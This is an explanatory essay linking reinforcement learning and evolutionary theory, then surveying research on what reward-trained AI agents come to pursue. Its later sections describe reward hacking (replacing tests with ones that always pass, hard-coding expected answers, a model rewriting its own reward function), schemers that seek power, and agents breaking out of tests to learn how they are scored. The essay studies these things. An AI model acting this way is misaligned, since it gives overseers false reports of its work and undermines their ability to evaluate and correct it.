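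Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe a second experiment in which the agent has to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning then. Singh and colleagues compare this to play and curiosity, which animals show too early in life to have learned that they lead to food.

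In these experiments, the inherited reward function captures what is true in every environment, such as the need for water, while the learned value function captures what is true only in the present one, such as where the water is. The researchers found the rewards by testing every candidate, so the experiments show which rewards evolution would favour if they arose, but not that they do arise.

A badly chosen reward can also make learning harmful to fitness. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that were rewarded for gaining energy, and the agents learned to neglect mating. Learning helped evolution only when mating was rewarded too.

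### Reproductive value

Reproductive value, an individual's expected contribution to future generations, is evolutionary theory's value function. Ronald Fisher defined it for individuals of a given age in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), and later biologists extended it to other states, such as an animal's energy reserves.

Suppose we count only females and give a newborn a value of 1. The reproductive value of a female in state s is then

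v(s) = b(s) + (1/g) Σ p(s′|s)v(s′)

Here b(s) is the number of daughters she can expect this year, p(s′|s) is her probability of surviving into state s′ next year, and g is the factor by which the population grows each year. Dividing by g makes later births count for less, because a daughter born into a larger population is a smaller share of it. The equation has the same form as the value function, with daughters as the reward and 1/g as the discount γ. If the population grows by 5% a year, the discount is about 0.95.

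For example, an adult in a bird population of constant size might raise two daughters a year and survive to the next year half the time. If each daughter counts as 1, the adult's value is 4, because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. A newborn becomes an adult one time in four, so her value is 0.25 × 4 = 1, which matches the 1 counted for each daughter. If an injury halves an adult's chance of surviving this winter, her value immediately falls to 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 3, although she may still raise two daughters this year. A TD learner with the right estimates would also register this loss at the moment of injury, as a TD error of −1.

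But natural selection does not respond to that fall. The bird's genes become rarer only if she actually dies early or raises fewer young. No process compares the values of different states and produces the mutations that would lead to better ones.

Natural selection has no counterpart to a critic, but selective breeding comes closer because people have added one. Dairy breeders now choose young bulls using estimates based on their DNA, before the bulls have daughters whose milk can be measured, so an error in the estimates changes which genes spread.

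Animals' behaviour may respond to something like reproductive value. A bird that accepts more risk to find food when its reserves are low acts as if it valued food more at those times. Biologists such as Alasdair Houston and John McNamara calculate the best behaviour of this kind by backward induction, as the maze planner did. The bird doesn't need to do the calculation, because hunger, shaped by selection, can roughly substitute for it.

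### Reinforcers as predictors of fitness

Matthias Borgstede and Frank Eggert made the most developed attempt to fit such substitutes into a theory of selection, in *The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement* (2021). They treat an animal's behaviour on many similar occasions as a population and apply a version of the Price equation to it. An animal can't wait to see how each action affects its number of offspring, so they replace fitness with something that predicts it statistically, such as the amount of food obtained. A reinforcer, on their account, is a predictor of this kind. In simplified form, the average amount of a behaviour changes by

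Δb̄ = β · Cov(b, p) + δ

Here b is the amount of the behaviour on one occasion, p is the amount of the reinforcer, β is how much expected fitness rises with each unit of the reinforcer, and δ covers every other cause of change.

Suppose a bird digs for 20% of the time on half its outings and finds one worm per outing. On the other half, it digs for 60% of the time and finds three. The covariance between digging and worms is 0.2. If each worm raises expected fitness by β = 0.1, the share of time spent digging increases by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or two percentage points. If the bird has eaten its fill, β is close to zero and finding worms no longer reinforces digging.

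An old complaint about the law of effect is that defining a reinforcer as whatever strengthens behaviour is circular. Borgstede and Eggert avoid this by defining reinforcers in terms of fitness, which biologists can in principle measure separately. Borgstede has since extended the theory to populations whose members differ, by weighting their fitness by reproductive value.

If β is the real relationship between a reinforcer and fitness, saccharin should not reinforce, since it provides no nourishment. Yet rats will work for it. Borgstede and Eggert could reply that sweetness predicted fitness for the rats' ancestors. That is surely right, but then the β that governs a rat's learning is an inherited weight, which may be out of date. The rat's actions are scored by this inherited evaluator and not by their own consequences for fitness, so the second mark of pure selection is missing for the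 same reason as in an actor-critic.

The theory also explains little about planning. In the devaluation experiments, rats pressed less although pressing had never brought them a worse result, so the covariance can't account for the change, and the equation assigns all of it to δ. The equation still balances, but as with the original Price equation, that doesn't show that selection caused the change. A defender can say that the theory describes learning on average and leaves the mechanism open. The theory is then compatible with critics and planners, but it can't be used to argue that they work by selection.

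### The level that AI training resembles

Natural selection acts on organisms through the offspring they actually leave. It fixes some behaviour at birth, but in animals that learn, it affects behaviour largely by shaping what they count as good and where their learning starts. Reward-based training of an AI system could be compared with either natural selection or learning within an animal's lifetime.

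| | Natural selection | Learning in one animal | Reward-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | genes in a population | connections in one brain | weights in one network |
| What provides the score | offspring actually left | inherited evaluators and learned predictions | a reward function chosen by developers, often with a critic |
| Starting point | earlier generations | genes | random weights, or weights from earlier training |

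The middle column more closely matches a single update. The network acts, an existing evaluator scores the result with a reward signal, and the same network changes without having to reproduce. Quintin Pope made a similar argument in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), reasoning that evolution shaped people's learning process and reward circuits, while their values came from learning within their lifetimes.

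In this comparison, developers take the place of natural selection. They choose the reward functions and starting weights, and keep the training methods that produce good models. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) similarly argue that AI systems have outsourced learning to human experts, who prepare the data and design the rewards for each stage of training. They propose an outer loop, inspired by evolution, that would set the starting states of a system's learning components and train a controller to switch between the components. Their claim that deployed models learn essentially nothing is too strong because it ignores in-context learning.

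In-context learning is also the best reason to compare training with evolution instead. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made that comparison in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), because training, like evolution, can produce a system that carries out its own search. The bandit networks fit this description fairly well, with training as the outer loop and the inner learner corresponding to the animal's learning.

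People therefore disagree partly because they have different learners in mind. Training resembles learning within a life if the learner is the network whose weights are changing, and evolution if the learner is a process that runs inside the trained network. Even in the second case, gradient training directly adjusts the weights that carry out the process, whereas natural selection can shape a brain only through genes. Choosing an analogy also can't settle the factual question of how much of a trained model's behaviour comes from evaluation inside the network and how much from responses that reward strengthened directly. Large language models make the comparison harder because they learn to predict text before they receive any reward. Like a newborn animal, such a model starts reinforcement learning with a lot of structure, but this structure comes from text and was never needed to keep an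 organism alive.

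## What agents with critics and planners come to pursue

Training by reward changes what an agent does, but the same behaviour can serve different aims. An agent that always goes Left in the two-room maze might be pursuing the reward, or the food that comes with it, or it might have a habit of going Left. An observer can't tell which, at least until someone moves the food. An agent that plans must compare outcomes before it acts, and it often does so using a learned estimate instead of the reward itself. What it pursues then depends on which outcomes it has learned to rate highly.

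### Turner's argument about reward

Researchers have often assumed that a capable agent trained on reward will try to get as much reward as it can. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward over completing the task when it can't do both. If it had to choose, a cleaning robot of this kind would increase its reward counter rather than put the rubbish in the bin.

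Turner doubts that training usually produces such agents. Suppose a person trains the robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in the bin. When the button is pressed, the robot's network is dealing with rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens how it handles those. The robot may later learn what the button does, but no earlier update has made it act to get the button pressed. If it pressed the button itself, training would gradually turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of collecting rubbish, so a robot that aims to get rubbish into bins has a reason to leave the button alone.

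The essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. Turner corrected this in November 2022, because it isn't true of policy gradients in general. The gradient changes whichever weights would make the action more probable, including weights that contributed little to the choice. The corrected claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

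Turner argues that even if training selects agents for getting reward, it doesn't follow that they will want reward, because evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. The evolution example shows only that selecting for something can fail to produce agents that pursue it.

Turner's other, more informative reply is that selection for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects. In the replicator equation, all three have the same fitness, so their relative shares never change. Which one the agent ends up with depends on what its network was already disposed to learn.

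### Testing the dispute in the maze

Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, objected that Turner's thesis covers only a narrow class of agents, and that agents which plan with a model do optimize reward. In 2023, Turner added a note to the essay limiting the thesis to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Turner agreed with Branwen that a planner optimizes reward if most of its power comes from search on an explicit reward, as in backward induction, but denied that this holds for AlphaZero, which uses a learned estimate to score the positions at the edge of its search. Such a system might instead optimize something that correlated with reward in training, such as capturing pieces.

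Gwern answered that a deep enough tree search reaches the true result despite any errors in the estimates, and that the network only stores in advance what a longer search would find. Go programs of this type also give up points to make a narrow win safer, as one would expect if they optimize the reward, which depends only on winning.

The two-room maze shows where each of them is right. Suppose several agents have finished training there, and the designers then raise the reward for action 1 in room B from 3 to 10. If an agent has a model, its model includes the new reward, but none of the agents has returned to the maze since the change.

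| Agent | What it compares at the start | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with REINFORCE | nothing, since its preferences already favour Left | Left |
| Searches both steps, using explicit rewards | 4 and 10 | Right |
| Searches one step, then uses learned values | 4 and 3 | Left |

Gwern is right about the planner that searches both steps, and Turner about the one that stops after the first. In a maze this small, a designer can add the second step. In Go, the search seldom reaches the end of the game until late in play, so most moves depend heavily on the learned values. Searching more made KataGo harder to beat but didn't remove its weakness, which is a reason not to rely on the limit of infinite search.

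Gwern also argues that training eventually corrects the learned values. In the maze, this requires a visit to room B, which the one-step planner would make only by chance or because its designers had made it explore.

Part of the disagreement is over what "reward" means. Suppose room B also contains a switch that makes the reward counter show 100 without producing any food. A planner whose model predicts the counter would use the switch, but one that calculates reward by a fixed rule from the food it expects to get would ignore it. AlphaZero is the second type, because it determines who has won from the rules of the game, and its model contains no counter. So even with unlimited search it would pursue winning, and would not be a reward optimizer by Turner's definition. MuZero, which learns to predict the reward signal, could in principle come closer to being one.

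### Plans scored by a learned value function

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects the most powerful future AI to resemble the brain, which Byrnes describes as roughly an actor-critic that also plans with a model. Such an agent evaluates plans with its learned value function, not the reward, so it pursues whatever that function rates highly. Training pulls the ratings toward the reward, but the two can differ for plans unlike any the agent has carried out, and an inventive agent produces many such plans.

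Byrnes divides the possible failures into two groups. In outer misalignment, also called specification gaming or reward hacking, the reward is wrong. For example, a program that earns reward when its code passes a set of tests might replace the tests with ones that always pass. In inner misalignment, also called goal misgeneralization, the reward is right but the value function has generalized badly from it. The one-step planner is a mild case, because it kept going Left after the reward in room B had risen to 10.

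Byrnes thinks that if an agent keeps learning while it works, bad generalization matters less than many researchers suppose, because the reward corrects the value function as soon as the agent carries out a plan. He allows two exceptions: irreversible actions, such as editing its own reward function or creating another AI, and experiences that the agent deliberately avoids.

Another exception is the critic that kept a single value estimate for two levers. It continued to favour the worse door even though it learned from every trip. Reward can correct a value function only if the function can give different values to the relevant situations.

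In a later post, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that such agents would be ruthless by default (ASI is artificial superintelligence). An AI can't do something very difficult by choosing actions at random. Byrnes argues that, in practice, it must either have searched for actions that would lead to outcomes it favoured or have imitated people. A search selects whatever actions score best. If the objective is for a person to be happy, drugging the person may score well. A penalty for lying becomes in effect a penalty for getting caught. An AI that imitates people, by contrast, picks up their restraint along with their skills.

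Byrnes thinks today's language models owe almost all their ability to imitation, and illustrates this with figures he admits are invented. A model's chance of producing a difficult proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after it has learned to predict text, and 30% after reinforcement learning. Learning to predict text would then account for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten. Even if these guesses are close, the last two and a half factors of ten could still have a large effect on what the model pursues. A commenter on the 2026 post pointed out that reinforcement learning has also become a larger part of training. Byrnes agrees that language models would become more dangerous if more of their ability came from it.

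The argument for ruthlessness also depends on what the value function leaves out. Byrnes accepts that an agent can care about how it reaches an outcome as well as about the outcome, and thinks that people do so because evolution gave them social instincts. But Byrnes claims that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function with the same effect, so the argument could fail if designers learn to write better ones.

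### Why people avoid heroin

Most people know that heroin would produce a very large reward in their brains, and they still don't want to take it. This would be hard to explain if people simply aimed for whatever would excite the brain's reward system.

The explanation is that a critic's response to an event differs from its present rating of a plan that leads to the event. Suppose someone's critic rates taking heroin at −5, because the person expects it to ruin their life, while the drug itself would produce an immediate reward of 10. A planner that uses the present rating stays away. If the person took the drug once, and the harm came too late to affect the update, a step size of 0.5 would change the rating to

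−5 + 0.5 × [10 − (−5)] = 2.5

Byrnes describes an agent that deliberately avoids an experience, as when a person never tries a drug. One dose would be enough to make the plan of taking it look attractive. Because the person never takes that dose, the reward never corrects the plan's current low rating.

Turner uses a similar example against the mathematical guarantees for reinforcement learning. Value iteration, which repeatedly updates a table of values for every state, is certain to find the policy with the most reward, provided it covers all the states. If cocaine on the other side of the world brought enough reward, its high value would spread back through the table from state to state until the agent set out to get it. But an agent in the real world would soon die if it tried every action.

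The aversion to heroin could also come from the actor instead of the critic. A lifetime of rewards may have trained habits that steer a person away from drugs without the critic rating the plan at the time. An outcome devaluation test could in principle distinguish these explanations. If the person learned that a certain drug was harmless, an aversion based on planning should weaken at once, but one stored in the actor should persist for a while.

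The agent affects which experiences will train it, and a planner with a good enough model can foresee how an experience would change its own values. Pure selection has no counterpart to this, because an organism can't predict how a mutation would affect its descendants and then avoid it.

### When a means becomes an end

A value function rates states partly for what they lead to, so it gives high ratings to means as well as ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied what happens when some of this value gets into the reward. If r is the true reward and V the value function of the best policy, a proxy reward r̂ conflates the two to degree β when, apart from shifting and rescaling,

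r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

Their example has three states. An agent waits for fruit to ripen, which has a 1 in 98 chance at each step. It then climbs a ladder, for a reward of −1, and picks the fruit, for a reward of 201, after which it has to wait again. It can also stay on the ladder for as long as it likes, with a reward of −1 per step. A full round takes 100 steps on average and gives a total reward of 200, or 2 per step. The value of a state here is how much the total reward expected from then on exceeds this average.

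| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On the ladder | −1 | 196 | 8.85 |
| Picking fruit | 201 | 199 | 200.9 |

Under the proxy, a full round earns about 2.1 per step, but staying on the ladder earns 8.85. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore climbs the ladder and never leaves it. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible in this world. With these numbers, a β of about 1.5% is enough to cause this behavior.

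Marklund and colleagues prove that in this three-state world, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the best policy under the proxy earns −1 per step if the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough. They expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't often revisit high-reward states but can easily stay in a state with high value and low reward. They have not proved this, and they say their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases.

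An agent makes this mistake when it counts value at every step as if it were reward. An agent with an ordinary critic doesn't, because the ladder's high value cancels out of the TD error if the agent stays there. With exact values, and with the average reward of 2 subtracted at each step, staying on the ladder gives a TD error of −1 − 2 + 196 − 196 = −3, while moving on to pick the fruit gives −1 − 2 + 199 − 196 = 0. A planner that adds up predicted rewards and counts the learned value once, at the end of its plan, also avoids this particular error.

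People can cause this without meaning to. In a common method of training from human feedback, a person compares two short stretches of behaviour, and an algorithm fits a reward function to the choices. The algorithm assumes that the person judges only the rewards within each stretch, but a person may well prefer the stretch that ends in a more promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant if people choose this way, the comparisons are between single steps from the same state, and there is enough data to connect all the states. In Byrnes's terms this is an outer failure, because the reward is already wrong before any critic learns from it.

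### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) is a broader proposal that treats an agent's aims as the things training selects. It describes an AI in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. Mallen and Shlegeris intend the model to predict behaviour, and don't claim that the network contains separate parts for beliefs and motives.

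They draw a graph of causes and effects to judge how strongly training favours a motivation. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. The reward determines which patterns gain influence, and influence after training allows the AI to bring about other things. Suppose the AI is motivated to get a high reward figure in the log files. Training strengthens this motivation if the AI can raise the figure only by passing more tests, but not if it can edit the logs without changing the reward used in training.

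Three kinds of motivation come out as maximally fit:

| Kind | What it aims at | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | reward, its own influence, or something closely tied to them | continues to do what would score well |
| Schemer | a long-term goal that requires influence after training | tries to gain power |
| Optimal kludge | a mixture of narrower aims that together earn the most reward | depends on the mixture |

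All three can behave identically during training. If the reward has flaws, the motivations the developers intended are usually less fit than any of the three, because an AI that simply follows instructions passes up the reward for exploiting those flaws. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the usual reasons for expecting reward-seekers, namely that seeking reward is a simple goal and needs no roundabout reasoning, also apply to other fitness-seekers.

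Besides fitness, the model includes an implicit prior, which covers everything other than selection that makes one pattern more likely than another. For example, simpler motivations may be easier for a network to represent, and training on human text may favour human-like ones. Fitness and the prior combine roughly as in Bayes' rule. If the intended motivation is initially six times as likely as reward-seeking, and selection favours reward-seeking by a factor of three, the intended motivation is still twice as likely at the end. Mallen and Shlegeris also expect real training to stop well short of the fittest behaviour, partly because models never try some of the tricks that would get more reward.

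For agents with critics, the model must also account for the critic's errors. Training strengthens whatever the critic scores well, so a motivation can be fit because the critic overestimates the value of the motivation's results, as it did with the freeloading trip to the right-hand lever.

A larger gap concerns agents that think about what they want. Mallen has since written that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. A person can give up an ambition after thinking it over, without being rewarded or punished for pursuing it. If AI systems come to do this often, the model describes at most the motivations they start from. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) similarly warns that an AI's motivations may change during deployment, since copies of it could influence one another.

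### Agents that miss the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on what trained agents pursue in simple video games. The agents were trained with PPO, so each had an actor and a critic but no planner. In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

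Turner's argument about correlates of reward would predict this failure, because going to the end had always earned the same reward as going to the coin. The failure became much rarer even when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to train an agent that could find a coin anywhere.

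Langosco and colleagues also found that the actor and the critic had learned different things. The actor had learned to move right and would run past the wall that normally marks the end of a level. The critic gave its highest value to touching the wall. During training, the coin, the wall and the right-hand side were in the same place, so the rewards never revealed the difference.

This result limits how far one can infer an agent's aims from its critic. A planner that used this critic to score its plans would presumably stop at the wall, but the actual agent ran past it. Byrnes's account therefore applies only to agents that use their value function to choose actions. Neither the actor nor the critic had learned to go for the coin, although the coin was the only source of reward.

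The experiments can't show that the agents had a goal in any strong sense. Langosco and colleagues propose testing for one by comparing how probable an agent's path is if it is pursuing some reward with how probable it is if it is following an arbitrary fixed policy, but they did this calculation only in a small grid world. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, in which case the agent never preferred the end of the level to the coin.

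In another game, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze, and when they then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem 89% of the time. Reward had favoured colour and shape equally, so this preference must have come from the network, the training method or the images. In a separate game, agents earned reward by opening chests with keys. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was worth collecting. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agents still tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. They may have come to value keys for their own sake, or they may have kept a habit that had earned reward in training.

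*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the problem on a larger scale, with agents from more than 100 training pipelines and over 250 unfamiliar environments for each. It examines whether people can predict what an agent will do in an unfamiliar environment if they know how it was trained. Such predictions are especially important for AI systems trained in several stages, and researchers know little about how one stage changes the effect of the next.

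### What language-model experiments can tell apart

The July 2026 study by Barzdukas and colleagues, which introduced Alice and Bob, shows the same ambiguity in language models. Rewarding correct answers on the A questions favours Alice, but it would have equally favoured a policy that answered every question correctly. The model became Alice because the researchers had supplied Alice and not the other policy, so the implicit prior, in the behavioral selection model's terms, decided the outcome.

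Barzdukas and colleagues then built more elaborate mixtures. One had six sets of tasks, and after training on any three, the model refused the other three. Another used tasks labelled with the years 2024 to 2027. Training on the 2025 tasks improved the model on those but not on later ones, and further training on the 2026 tasks didn't improve it on the 2027 tasks. This casts some doubt on Byrnes's claim that continued learning corrects bad generalization, because each correction applied only to the tasks the model had just trained on. The study can't show how often ordinary training produces such policies, and they say that real failures may look quite different. It also doesn't show that Alice wants anything, since a fixed rule about labels would produce the same answers.

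Evidence about whether language models seek reward is harder to interpret. Models often find unintended ways to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into their code. Gwern takes this as evidence that they optimize reward. Turner replies that it shows only that the reward has loopholes, because a model can exploit a loophole without caring about the reward signal. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model, after training that encouraged smaller kinds of cheating, had the chance to rewrite its own reward function and did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. That counts against a strong drive to control the reward signal, but a model that sought reward only by ordinary means would also have left the function alone.

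Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. In the original essay, he assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after training had given it other aims. But language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so they could already have a tendency to seek it, which reinforcement learning could strengthen. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to turn them into reward optimizers.

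A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. If it writes that some step will bring a higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, or seeking reward for the sake of some other goal. Actions can be just as ambiguous. Suppose some agents broke out of a test mainly to learn how it scored them. Reward-seekers would want to know this, but so would schemers that needed a good score to keep their influence, or agents with a habit of looking up the marking scheme.

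Developers can distinguish some of these motives by making them conflict. Mallen and Shlegeris describe tests in which developers credibly offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to train that tendency away. An AI that sought influence would refuse in order to protect its position. An AI that disliked causing harm would also refuse, so a refusal rules out much less than an acceptance does.
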